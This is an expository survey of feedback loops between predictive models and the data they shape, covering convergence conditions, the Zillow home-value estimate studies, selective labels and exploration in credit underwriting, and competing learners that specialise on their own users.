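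A condition based on a single total can be too strict because it ignores which agents affect which. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) instead uses a matrix that records how much each agent's model can change every other agent's next fit. Simultaneous retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. For example, suppose four lenders form a ring and each affects only the next one, with a strength of 0.6. The square root of Narang and colleagues' total is 1.2, so their condition doesn't guarantee convergence, but the spectral radius is 0.6, so retraining does converge.

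Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems with a spectral radius above 1 in which no learner that relies on its own local information can avoid accumulating losses for a long time. Other markets with a spectral radius above 1 may still be stable, because the matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction. Influences that offset each other in reality therefore still add up in the matrix.

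Finding a stable point can also be computationally hard. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, the general problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no efficient method is known. This is true even for squared error and data that respond linearly. The difficulty comes from many parameters confined to a limited range. With one parameter, as in the car dealer example, simple algebra gives the answer.

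Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by accepting a mixture of models instead of a single one. They consider "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If an operator picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no fixed model would do better on average on the data the mixture generates. This result holds however people respond to predictions, and for any number of players if all of them use no-regret algorithms.

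This is a weaker kind of stability, because the average can be stable while individual models keep swinging. With several players, each draw from the mixture also takes every player's model from the same round, so competing firms would have to coordinate their random choices to deploy it. The result does not contradict the proof of chaos, which concerns fixed learning rates, because the gradient method that Farina and Perdomo analyse takes smaller and smaller steps.

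The approach can also require many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen models a year. Their new method needs far fewer deployments when the operator wants high accuracy. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the operator can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

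### Where real markets differ

Most convergence results assume that a small change in a model has a small effect on the data. Farina and Perdomo call this kind of restriction "patently false in practice". They point to public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff, because students just below it get help and those just above do not. A lender's approval threshold can create a similar jump, and then no finite ε describes the response.

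The theory also assumes that each operator's loss is known, fixed and usually convex. But firms care about profit, which may have a different shape from prediction error, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that without convexity, the available guarantees cover only points where the slope of the loss is small, and these may not be stable points. The basic theory also assumes that the environment responds only to the current models, although a borrower's credit history carries the effects of past decisions into later ones. Finally, it assumes that outcomes are observed for everyone in the data, but a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

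The car dealers' result depends most on the assumption that they update simultaneously. If the four dealers update in turn, and each sees the price that results from the others' latest forecasts, their forecasts converge to the stable price. Starting from the same $100 error, every forecast is within $12 of that price after each dealer has updated three times, whereas with simultaneous updates the forecasts are $173 off by then. In this simplified model, updating in turn leads to convergence for any number of dealers, as long as each one's influence is below 1. Real sellers update on their own schedules and with delays, so their behaviour could resemble either case.

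Hardly anyone has tested these thresholds in a real market. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an operator sees only the response to the model it deployed, and that borrowers may take years to change their finances before they reapply. The operator would also have to separate performative drift from drift with outside causes. Most experiments therefore add a simulated response to an existing dataset. Perdomo and colleagues did this for credit scoring, using real borrowers' records and a formula for how applicants would change them to get a better score.

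## A measured loop: home-value estimates and sale prices

Housing is one of the few markets where researchers have measured the separate steps of a feedback loop. Zillow, the most popular US property website, publishes an automated valuation called the Zestimate for about 104 million homes. Sellers can check it before they choose an asking price, and buyers see it just below that price on the listing page. Zillow calculates it largely from the asking and sale prices of similar homes nearby, known as comparables. An estimate that is too high can therefore raise one home's price, which then raises the estimates for its neighbours. The valuation algorithm is the only automated agent in this loop, and its errors spread from one home to the next through the prices that sellers ask and buyers pay.

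The two main papers on this loop seem to conflict. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, conclude that errors fade. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, conclude that the algorithm can become so overconfident that prices no longer reflect what homes are worth.

### From estimate to price and back

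Fu and colleagues collected Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They couldn't simply compare estimates with prices, because a good location raises both. Instead, they used Zillow's updates to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Each update changed how the algorithm turned features such as floor area into a value, so estimates jumped while the homes stayed the same. The method works as long as buyers and sellers did not change their own views of those features in the same way at the same time.

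The loop has four steps:

1. The owner of an unlisted home sees the estimate and chooses an asking price. A 1% higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.733%.
2. Zillow revises the estimate to bring it closer to the asking price.
3. Buyers see both numbers. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher revised estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%.
4. Zillow uses the sale price to revise its estimates for that home and for similar ones.

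The figure for sale prices is uncertain. It comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require disclosure of sale prices. Without the June update, the figure drops to 0.054% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. However, Yu (2020) studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and also found that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the Zestimate.

For the last step, Malik and Manzoor looked at homes whose set of comparables changed because of a new sale nearby. When the average sale price of the comparables rose by 1%, the home's own estimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%.

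### A simulation with a missing path

To see how these effects combine, Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes, each with a normal sale price of 100 and a normal asking price of 102. Every week a few came on the market, and the estimate for unlisted homes became an average of the previous week's sale prices and slightly scaled-down asking prices. After 20 weeks, they raised the estimates by 20% on average. Prices jumped, fell quickly and were back to normal after about 60 weeks. When they instead raised one week's sale prices by 20%, prices recovered in about 20 weeks.

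They give two reasons. Each measured effect is below 1, so an error shrinks at every step, and averaging over many comparables reduces the influence of any one home's unusual price.

The equations in their Appendix B.1 leave something out, though. The simulated sale price is

sale price = 100 + 0.081 × (estimate − 100)

The 0.081 measures the effect of the estimate among homes with the same asking price. A mistaken estimate has a far larger effect on the asking price itself, which this equation omits. In the real data, a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.939% higher sale price, so the path through the asking price would pass on 0.733 × 0.939, or about 0.69, of an error in the estimate. The direct path adds about 0.11, rather than 0.081, because the simulated estimate rises further once the home is listed. Together they pass on about 0.8 of the error, so an estimate that was 20% too high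 would raise the sale price by about 16%, compared with about 2% in the simulation.

Errors would still fade. The new estimates combine asking prices, which pass on about 0.72 of the previous error, and sale prices, which would now pass on 0.8 instead of 0.11. Any weighted average of 0.72 and 0.8 is below 1, so the loop gain is too. But the recovery would be slower, and sale prices would be much further off in the meantime, so the 60-week figure is not a forecast.

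The true figure is probably lower than 0.8, because the 0.939 is not a causal effect. Sellers ask more for better homes, and buyers would pay more for those homes anyway. Buyers don't have that reason to pay more when an asking price is high only because of a bad estimate.

Malik and Manzoor measured the total effect directly. They compared homes that Zillow had overvalued at listing with homes it had undervalued, using the updated algorithm's estimate for the same date as the benchmark. The estimation errors of the two groups differed by 14.2 percentage points, and their sale prices by 2.22%, so about 15% of an error in the estimate reached the sale price. This share, which Malik and Manzoor call "reliance", ranged from about 10% for large, expensive homes to about 50% for small, cheap ones. Multiplying reliance by the effect of comparables on estimates gives a loop gain of about 0.1 for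 the average home and about 0.4 for the cheapest.

The papers' findings on asking prices differ sharply. In Malik and Manzoor's comparison, asking prices differed by only 1.4%, about a tenth of the gap in estimates, whereas Fu and colleagues found an effect of 0.733. Both used Zillow data from the same three urban areas and partly the same months. Malik and Manzoor assume that the updated estimate for a past date did not draw on the later sale. If it did, their method would understate reliance. Fu and colleagues' method would give wrong results if buyers' tastes shifted in the months around an update. Their effect fell to 0.579 when they looked only at about a month on either side of each update.

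The disagreement matters even though errors fade in both cases. A loop gain of 0.1 makes a standing bias in the algorithm about a tenth larger, while a gain of 0.8 makes it five times as large.

### The COVID-19 test

Fu and colleagues also followed a real disturbance, the shock to housing demand when the US government declared a national emergency in March 2020. Homes listed in the four weeks before the declaration already had asking prices, so any surprise in their sale prices, measured against those asking prices, reflected the shock's effect on local demand. After adjusting for the type of home, the area and the pattern of 2019, the researchers separated zip codes where sale prices were more than one percentage point higher than expected from those where they were more than one point lower. They then followed homes listed later in both groups. If the loop kept disturbances going, the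 gap between the groups should have lasted or grown.

The table shows how much higher the figures were in the zip codes with a positive surprise.

| Homes listed in 2020 | Estimate before listing | Asking price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

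The gap in sale prices was statistically significant only in May and June, and the gap in asking prices only from May to August. Fu and colleagues point out that the gaps would have persisted if their measure had picked up lasting changes in demand, so the fading is evidence against that explanation.

The evidence is less clear for the estimates themselves. Their gap was still 4.0% at the end of the year, almost the same as in the summer, and it lost statistical significance partly because the measurement became less precise. The test also had no comparison market without Zestimates, so it cannot show whether the loop slowed the recovery. It is good evidence against errors that keep growing but weaker evidence against errors that fade slowly.

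### How an algorithm becomes overconfident

Malik and Manzoor focus mainly on how accurate the algorithm appears. Nobody can observe a home's true value, so Zillow checks its estimates against sale prices, which the estimates have already influenced. Suppose a home is worth $500,000, the estimate is $550,000 and reliance is 20%. The home will sell for about $510,000, so Zillow records an error of $40,000 when the real error is $50,000. With a reliance of α, the recorded error is roughly 1 − α times the real one.

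Zillow displays a range around each estimate to show how confident it is. In the model, people decide how much to rely on the estimate by comparing its reported error, r, with the typical error of their own judgement, s:

α = s² / (s² + r²)

When the reported error falls, people rely more on the estimates. Sale prices then move closer to the estimates, which reduces the reported error further.

In Malik and Manzoor's example, homes are worth around $1 million, people's own error is $10,000, and the algorithm's error is $20,000 when the company tests it before publication. Reliance starts at 0.2, which reduces the reported error to $16,000. That raises reliance to 0.28, and the cycle repeats until reliance reaches 0.5 and the reported error falls to $10,000. The real error is still about $18,700. The other two rows of the table apply the same formulas to different starting errors.

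| Error measured before publication | Reliance at first | Final reliance | Final reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | $26,200 |
| $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 | $10,000 |
| $15,000 | 0.31 | 1 | $0 |

The more accurate algorithm produces the worse loop. If its initial error is less than twice people's own, their reliance on it rises to 1, and every home sells for exactly its estimate. The algorithm then appears perfect, but each new estimate is just an average of earlier ones, so sale prices don't reflect changes in buyers' tastes.

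Bargaining cannot remove this kind of error, because everyone shares it. Malik and Manzoor describe a $100 painting that people privately value at between $80 and $120. When they talk to one another, the sale price ends up within about $4 of $100. If everyone gives half the weight to an estimate of $110, their valuations centre on $105, and talking only brings them closer to $105.

A change Zillow made in June 2021 fits this account. In the three months after a major algorithm update, the displayed range was 24.66% wide on average, up from 22.69% in the three months before, even though the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%. A more accurate algorithm would normally justify a narrower range, so Malik and Manzoor suggest that the old range was too narrow and that Zillow corrected it. They call this plausible but do not treat it as confirmation of their model. Zillow may have had other reasons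 for changing the range, and both error figures compare estimates with sale prices that the estimates had influenced.

A platform that measured reliance could correct its reported error, doubling it if reliance were 0.5. It could also train the algorithm only on sales of homes whose estimates it had hidden, although buyers might still look up the neighbours' estimates. Malik and Manzoor doubt that platforms have much incentive to do either, since an estimate that looks accurate attracts visitors and advertising.

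### What remains in dispute

The two papers largely agree on individual prices. Malik and Manzoor write that a mistake in one home's estimate gets "slowly attenuated" because sellers also have other information. They also find that errors are unrelated across homes, so the loop does not create a market-wide bubble. But the algorithm's apparent accuracy and people's reliance on it do grow in their model.

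The two results are connected because reliance largely determines the loop gain for price errors. Errors disappear quickly at a reliance of 15% but hardly fade when reliance is near 100%. Fu and colleagues worked out what would follow if the effects they measured stayed fixed, and Malik and Manzoor ask whether those effects would stay fixed. Settling this would take measurements of reliance in the same market over many years, and neither dataset covers more than about two. Malik and Manzoor's data support the model's assumptions that people rely on the estimates and that recent sales determine the estimates, but not its prediction that reliance keeps rising.

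There are also reasons to expect reliance to stay below 1. Many people ignore the estimates or give them little weight, and those who understood the loop would discount the reported accuracy. If a neighbourhood became badly overpriced, homes there would stop selling at their estimates and people would lose trust in them. In Malik and Manzoor's simulations, overconfidence repeatedly builds up and collapses, at different times in different parts of the market. A study of a whole city over a short period could easily miss these cycles.

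Another objection, which Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, is that overestimates and underestimates need not cancel out, because owners respond to them strategically. Suppose that homes are worth $300,000 and that the estimates are $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the rest. In a seller's market, owners of overvalued homes accept the estimate and sell for $320,000. Owners of undervalued homes know their homes are worth more than the estimate and sell for $300,000. The average sale price is then $310,000, even though the average estimate is correct.

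Both kinds of error then spread to nearby homes. When an undervalued home sells for more than its estimate, the algorithm raises the neighbours' estimates, as if the location had become more valuable. The neighbours of an overvalued home that sells at its estimate conclude that the market has risen and ask for more. In simulations of a city with about a million homes, prices rose even without outside inflation, and rose faster when the estimates were less accurate.

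The result depends on strong assumptions that Silaghi and colleagues list: every home sells for the higher of the estimate and the informed owner's valuation, the seller's market never ends, and the algorithm never revises its valuation of the building itself. Real buyers resist high prices more than these assumptions allow. The dissertation *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* found that sellers whose Zestimates were too high listed at inflated prices, later cut them by 2% and took three days longer to sell on average. Even so, their homes sold for more than similar homes with Zestimates that were too low.

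Silaghi and colleagues also criticise Fu and colleagues for assuming that errors cancel. The criticism is only partly fair, because the simulated 20% shock was mostly in one direction and still faded. But that simulation had a fixed normal price for sales to return to, and its sellers treated overestimates and underestimates alike. If real sellers resist low estimates more than high ones, each round would add a small upward bias, and the loop's gain would determine how large the total bias became.

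### Benefits on average

An estimate can feed back into prices and still be useful. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a 2025 paper by Fu, Huang and colleagues, studied more than 4,000 homes listed in Pittsburgh between February and October 2019. The researchers modeled how buyers and sellers behave when they are unsure what a home is worth, and compared outcomes with and without the Zestimate. Miller reports in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* that with the estimates, buyers' surplus (the difference between what a home is worth to them and what they pay) was 5.4% higher and sellers' profits were 4.2% higher. Sellers who were surer of a home's value could wait for a buyer who really wanted it.

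Poor neighbourhoods gained most, with increases of 8.3% for buyers and nearly 5% for sellers, even though the Zestimate tends to be less accurate there. People in those areas had been less certain about home values, so even a rougher estimate helped them more.

These gains come from a model that treats the Zestimate as unbiased and leaves out bidding wars. If the loop gave the estimates a lasting bias, the benefits could be smaller. The findings are consistent with Malik and Manzoor's model, in which sellers also earn more on average as reliance on the estimates rises, because they spend less time and money working out what a home is worth. But sellers in that model also face more risk, since the estimate for their home may be far too low. Most families can't average out such losses the way a company that trades hundreds of homes can, because they sell only one home at a time.

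## Underwriting when the outcomes of refused applicants are never seen

When a home sells, the sale price provides some check on the valuation algorithm's estimate, even if the estimate influenced the price. A lender gets no such check on its refusals. Researchers call the outcomes in its records selective labels, because a label is the outcome a model learns to predict and the lender's own decisions select which labels it sees.

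The process repeats in four steps:

1. A model scores each applicant.
2. The lender approves those above a threshold and refuses the rest.
3. Over the following months or years, the lender learns which of the approved applicants repaid.
4. It retrains the model on those records and uses it to score the next applicants.

A lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its applications. In 2012, the US online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications that were usable for the analysis in *Hidden Tails* (2026), and it made 53,367 loans. None of the 180,903 applications from people with credit scores below 660 led to a loan, so the repayment records contain nobody with a score in that range.

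### Two mistakes, one of them visible

Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default, so it breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay. It has overestimated the repayment rate of one group of applicants and underestimated that of another by the same amount.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate the lender expects | 95% | 85% |
| True repayment rate | 85% | 95% |
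| Profit per loan the lender expects | $50 | −$50 |
| True profit per loan | −$50 | $50 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |
| New repayment records | Yes | None |

After 200 loans to Group A, about 170 borrowers have repaid instead of the expected 190. This ten-point shortfall is unlikely to be bad luck, because the standard error of the observed rate (its typical sampling error) is about 2.5 percentage points. The lender has lost about $10,000, but it corrects its estimate and stops lending to the group.

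The mistake about Group B costs just as much per applicant, but the loss never appears in the accounts, and the estimate stays uncorrected at 85%.

Group A is now in the same position. If its repayment rate later rises to 95%, the lender won't find out, and its decision to refuse the group, which was correct at first, will be a mistake.

The lender could test its estimate for Group B by approving 200 of its members at random. About 190 would repay, a rate of 95%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The observed rate would be more than three standard errors above break-even and more than six above the lender's estimate. The choice has to be random, because 200 hand-picked applicants might repay well even if the group as a whole did not.

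The test would lose $10,000 if the lender's estimate is right. If the true rate is 95%, the test would instead earn $10,000, and lending to the next 1,000 applicants from the group would earn another $50,000. Ignoring the small chance of a misleading sample, the test is worthwhile if the lender thinks there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the true rate is 95%, so a lender that is sure of its estimate will never run it.

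### How a second lender spreads the mistake

A second lender in this example estimates from its own records that 93% of Group B repay. It would normally approve them, but it treats a recent refusal by another lender as a sign of risk and takes five percentage points off its estimate. Its estimate for anyone the first lender has recently refused therefore drops to 88%, and it refuses them too.

If the first lender follows the same rule, its estimate for these applicants falls from 85% to 80%. Its error grows from 10 points to 15, although nobody in the group has missed a payment. The lender now expects the 200-loan test to lose $20,000, so it has even less reason to try it.

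The second lender can still learn from members of Group B who apply to it first. They have no refusal on record, so they get loans and mostly repay. But their repayments can't show whether the five-point deduction is justified, because everyone in the group it applies to is refused. A correction could spread from the first lender to the second, as the error did. If the first lender ran the test and began approving Group B, the second would have no new refusals to penalise.

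Lenders may not see one another's refusals directly, but *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a refusal can indirectly lower an applicant's credit score. The refused applicant applies for other loans, and the resulting credit checks, called hard inquiries, lower the score.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured the effect of such a drop in score. They compared people on either side of the cutoff in a rule that counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. The default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had negative entries in their credit reports, but did not change among people with clean records.

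The study shows that a lower score can itself cause defaults. It measured the effect of inquiries, whatever the lender then decided, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a refusal. If Group B consisted of people with earlier negative entries, an effect of the size measured would reduce its true repayment rate from 95% to about 92%, which is close to break-even.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders often try to fill the gap with reject inference, assigning outcomes to refused applicants so that the model can train on them too. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) develops a version in which a model trained on approved applicants labels refused ones, and the lender then retrains on the enlarged dataset and repeats the process.

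A simple version of this would not help Group B. The lender's model predicts that 85% will repay, so it labels 15% of the refused applicants as defaulters, and retraining returns the same 85%. With 10,000 of these invented records, the estimate would also appear to have a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points, so the lender would be more confident in it despite having no new evidence about repayment.

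Many methods assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features repay at the same rate. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tested a reject inference method on synthetic data that met this assumption, in 100 simulations of 500 lending rounds each. The method recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training on approved applicants alone. A lender cannot check the assumption from its own records because they don't include the outcomes of refused applicants. The assumption fails if, for instance, loan officers refused people because of something they noticed but did not record.

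Other methods allow for such hidden reasons but need a "shadow variable", a feature that helps predict repayment but had no influence of its own on the lender's decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a 2013 study he had co-authored on a German bank. The bank had approved 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the borrowers defaulted. The original study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had almost no influence on approval. Bücker found that it barely predicted repayment either, scoring 0.33 on a test of predictive strength for which the usual standard is 10.

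None of the bank's 13 features met both requirements. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment well enough, but it also strongly influenced approval. Bücker also found no usable feature in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. He argues that this is to be expected, since a lender trying to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them.

Checking a model against past refusals can also mislead. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a model on approved applications from small Malaysian businesses and applied it to 264 refused ones. The model rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk, which the paper presents as evidence that the refusals were not arbitrary. But nobody knows whether those businesses would have repaid. The result shows only that the model agrees with the lending decisions that selected its training data.

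Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, found that when lenders use reject inference and keep retraining, accuracy can rise while recall (the share of defaulters the model catches) collapses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. A model that flags 80 of them, along with 150 applicants who would repay, is 83% accurate. A model that flags 20 defaulters and 10 applicants who would repay is 91% accurate but misses four-fifths of the defaulters.

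Fairness audits have a similar problem. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show that filling in refused applicants' outcomes with predictions shifts a group's estimated repayment rate by its refusal rate times the average prediction error among those refused. If a lender refuses 60% of a group and underestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 10 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group is 6 points too low.

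One common fairness measure compares the share of creditworthy applicants that a lender approves in each group. An auditor who leaves out refused applicants cannot find a difference on this measure, because the share is then 100% for every group.

### Exploring near the threshold

Exploration means approving some applicants whom the current model would refuse, so that the lender has data on their outcomes instead of guesses. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, studied how a lender could do this while limiting which of these applicants it approves.

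Yang and colleagues first proved that, without exploration, a lender overestimates the typical scores of both people who repay and people who default. In their model, the lender uses these estimates to set an approval threshold that separates the two groups, but it sees outcomes only for applicants who scored above the old threshold. They conclude that the new threshold can therefore be too high as well. Approving a random share of applicants at every score removes the bias, but some of those loans go to people who are very unlikely to repay.

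Bounded exploration adds a score floor below which the lender approves no one. Suppose the lender thinks that defaulters' scores follow a bell curve centred on 580, with a standard deviation of 60, and it approves everyone from 640 up. The basic rule sets the floor at 520, so that the lender expects half of the defaulters between 520 and 640 to score below 580. The lender then approves a random share of applicants in that range. If clearly more than half of the defaulters there score below 580, the estimated centre is too high, and the lender lowers it. A more cautious version, which uses the curve's 60th percentile instead of its middle, would raise the floor to about 558.

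Yang and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values if the score distributions have a single peak, the lender never completely stops exploring, and the threshold stays between the two typical scores. The proof also assumes that the lender knows the shape of each distribution and has only one number to estimate. Any conclusions about people below the floor therefore come from the assumed shape. A lender like LendingClub could explore just below 660 and still have no direct evidence about applicants at 550.

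In their simulations, deeper exploration led to fewer wrong decisions overall. But shallower exploration did better when they gave much more weight to mistakes far from the threshold, such as approving someone with a very low score. They also tried the method on credit scores and on census records, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. One group in the census data had only 1,080 high earners, too few for the estimate to reach the true value.

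Small trial loans are a cheaper form of exploration, but their results are harder to interpret. Suppose half of the people who would default on a full loan manage to repay a small one. A group that repays full loans at 85% would then repay small ones at 92.5% and look profitable. Yang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, full loans correct the threshold faster. Small loans can still cost less in total, especially if many applicants would default and a default on a full loan loses much more than one on a small loan.

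### Exploring where the model is unsure

A lender can also focus its exploration on the applicants it knows least about. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that explores only among applicants for whom the 95% confidence interval around the predicted chance of repayment includes the approval threshold.

If the lender applied this rule to whole groups, it would help Group B only when the lender has few records on the group. If the 85% estimate rests on 50 old loans, its confidence interval runs from about 75% to 95%, which includes the 90% threshold, so the lender explores. If it rests on 2,000 old loans, the interval runs from about 83% to 87% and the lender does not explore. A confidence interval measures only the error from having few records, not the error from outdated or biased ones, so a lender with many bad records would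 explore too little.

Lee and colleagues compared five methods on 20,000 simulated applicants, reserving between 2% and 10% of each quarter for exploration. They varied how the data were biased against a minority group. No method was best in every case. Exploration that favoured applicants with a higher predicted chance of repayment was the most profitable in nearly every condition, ahead of the lender that did not explore. This suggests that exploration can pay for itself, but the simulated lender had the big advantage of starting with a quarter in which it knew every applicant's outcome. A real lender would have to approve everyone to get such data.

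Another method trained the model on the profits and losses of refused loans as well, estimating them from the model's own predictions of repayment instead of making exploratory loans. It greatly reduced the gap between groups when the recorded outcomes were biased. According to the paper's main text, this cost little or no profit, but in the appendix's detailed comparison the method was consistently the least profitable. It also did badly when the data on applicants' resources were biased, because its predictions for refused loans had the same bias.

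### Who pays for exploration

The lender pays for exploratory loans that default, at least at first. In Yang and colleagues' model, its costs are the money lost on those loans and the business lost by refusing good borrowers. Default also damages the borrower's credit record and makes it harder to get another loan, and this harm does not appear in the lender's accounts. If the lender does not explore, the harm falls on creditworthy applicants, who keep getting refused.

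Competition may weaken the incentive further. If lenders can buy repayment histories, a rival can learn from exploratory loans it did not fund. The lender that made the loans would bear the whole cost of correcting an error both lenders share.

Random approval also means two applicants with the same record can get different decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach anti-discrimination law in some circumstances, and that customers may consider it unfair even where it is legal. Restricting random approval to borderline cases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. All the cost figures in these two studies come from models or simulations, so they are a poor guide to what a particular bank would spend.

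### When approval also changes the borrower

So far, this example has mostly treated Group B's ability to repay as fixed. In reality, a loan can help someone build a credit history, and a refusal can leave them worse off. If years of refusals reduced the group's true repayment rate from 95% to 85%, the lender's estimate would become correct. A random test at that point would support the refusals, even though they had caused the decline.

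The usual measures of a good credit score may not discourage scores that cause defaults. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company has a reason to limit the defaults its scores cause if it wants accurate default forecasts, but not if it only wants to separate defaulters from everyone else, because the defaults it causes make its scores look better at telling the two groups apart.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines a model's effect on borrowers together with the missing outcomes of refused applicants. It shows that the missing outcomes can make retraining fail badly even if the model has no effect on borrowers.

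In one example, every applicant would repay. A single feature equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model multiplies this feature by a number θ, which cannot be negative, and the lender approves anyone whose result is at least zero. If the lender sees everyone's outcomes, retraining sets θ to 0 and the lender approves all applicants. But if it sees outcomes only for approved applicants and θ starts above zero, it approves only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to the highest value allowed. The lender becomes more confident in its model while refusing the other 90%, who would also have repaid. This deliberately simple example shows that records from approved applicants can push a model's predictions for refused applicants in the wrong direction.

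The proposed remedy, robust retraining, replaces a single guess about each refused applicant with a range. Suppose approved applicants with a score of 660 repay at 90%, and the lender assumes that the rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of score. The repayment rate must then be between 86% and 94% at a score of 640, and between 70% and 100% at 560. The lender retrains its model using the actual outcomes of approved applicants and assuming roughly the worst case within the range for refused ones.

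If retraining with all outcomes would converge, the distance between the robust model and the stable model eventually stays within

κ/(1 − η)

Here κ is the largest possible difference between one robust refit and a refit with all outcomes, and η is the bound on the loop gain, εβ/γ. The formula for a standing bias has the same form. With η at 0.8, missing outcomes can move the final model by up to five times κ. The value of κ is smaller if the lender refuses fewer people or can narrow the ranges. The result guarantees that robust retraining stays nearby, but not that it settles.

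Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on US credit score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each deployment, scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest. The changes were larger for people the model rated as more likely to repay. The model also had a penalty for scoring Black and white applicants differently.

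Robust retraining came closest to the stable model that a lender would reach if it saw every applicant's outcome, and its prediction loss was almost the same as that model's. Adding records from earlier deployments, as Khorsandi and colleagues had proposed for ordinary performative prediction, made almost no difference compared with using only the latest approvals. Old data can dampen a loop that overshoots, but here the old and new records were missing the same kinds of applicants.

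The method still depends on knowing how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. A lender with a fixed threshold can't estimate this from its own records, because they contain no repayment outcomes for applicants below the threshold. An estimate from 2,000 randomly approved applicants was 0.287 instead of the true 0.15. Using it made the ranges too wide and increased the final model's distance from the stable one from 0.212 to 0.363, but raised its loss by only 0.001. Robust retraining may therefore need only a rough estimate, but getting one requires either some random approvals or reliable expert knowledge.

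### Insurance

An insurer faces much the same problem, because it sees claims only from people it covers. These studies use loan applications, census records or simulated borrowers, and none tests its method on insurance claims. Lee and colleagues mention insurance pricing only briefly, noting that a customer who turns down an offer might have accepted a lower price, so the data depend on the customer's decision as well as the insurer's.

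Rare claims would also make exploration slower. Suppose an insurer breaks even if 1.5% of customers claim in a year. It refuses a group because it expects 2% of them to claim, but the true rate is 1%. With 200 random approvals, the standard error of the observed claim rate is 0.7 percentage points, larger than the half-point gap between the true rate and break-even. The insurer would need about 1,600 policies to reduce the standard error to half that gap. That is eight times as many approvals as the lender needed for Group B, and the result would still be less clear than the lender's.

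## Competing learners that see only their own customers

A lender's data omits the people it refuses and those who choose another lender. People tend to use the provider that suits them best, and only that provider learns how its prediction turned out. When that provider retrains on its customers' data, its model suits similar people even better, but it learns nothing about everyone else.

The idea goes back to *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020). In its simulations, several models start with small random samples and compete for a stream of users. Each model makes a prediction for each user, the user picks one model, and only that model receives the user's data. A parameter α sets how well users can tell which predictions are right. A user is e^α times as likely to pick a model that is right as one that is wrong, so the choice is random at α = 0, and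 at α = 2 a user is about seven times as likely to pick a correct model as an incorrect one.

When users chose well, four neural networks competing to recognise hand postures came to specialise. One became good at "stop", one at "fist", one at "fingers" and one at "point" and "grab", and each did poorly on the other postures. Among eight models predicting people's incomes, one came to specialise in men and another in women. Nobody had planned this specialisation, and the models differed only in their random starting samples, but a small advantage with one group attracted more users from that group, which increased the advantage.

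Ginart and colleagues compared these models with others that received the same number of randomly chosen users. The competing models were less accurate on the general population, and the gap grew as users got better at choosing. Yet users got better predictions when they could choose well. Adding competitors helped only up to a point. In one set of simulations the best number was 16, because with more competitors each model had too little data.

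A provider can therefore serve its customers well with an overspecialised model, which fits those customers but fails on other people. Overspecialisation becomes a problem when customers end up with a provider that doesn't suit them, or when a provider tries to expand.

### Loyal customers and shoppers

Customers often stay with a provider out of habit. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models each customer as having a fixed favourite provider. With probability τ, the customer goes to the favourite, and otherwise to the provider whose model has the lowest loss for that customer. The chosen provider sees the outcome and adjusts its model slightly, while the other models don't change.

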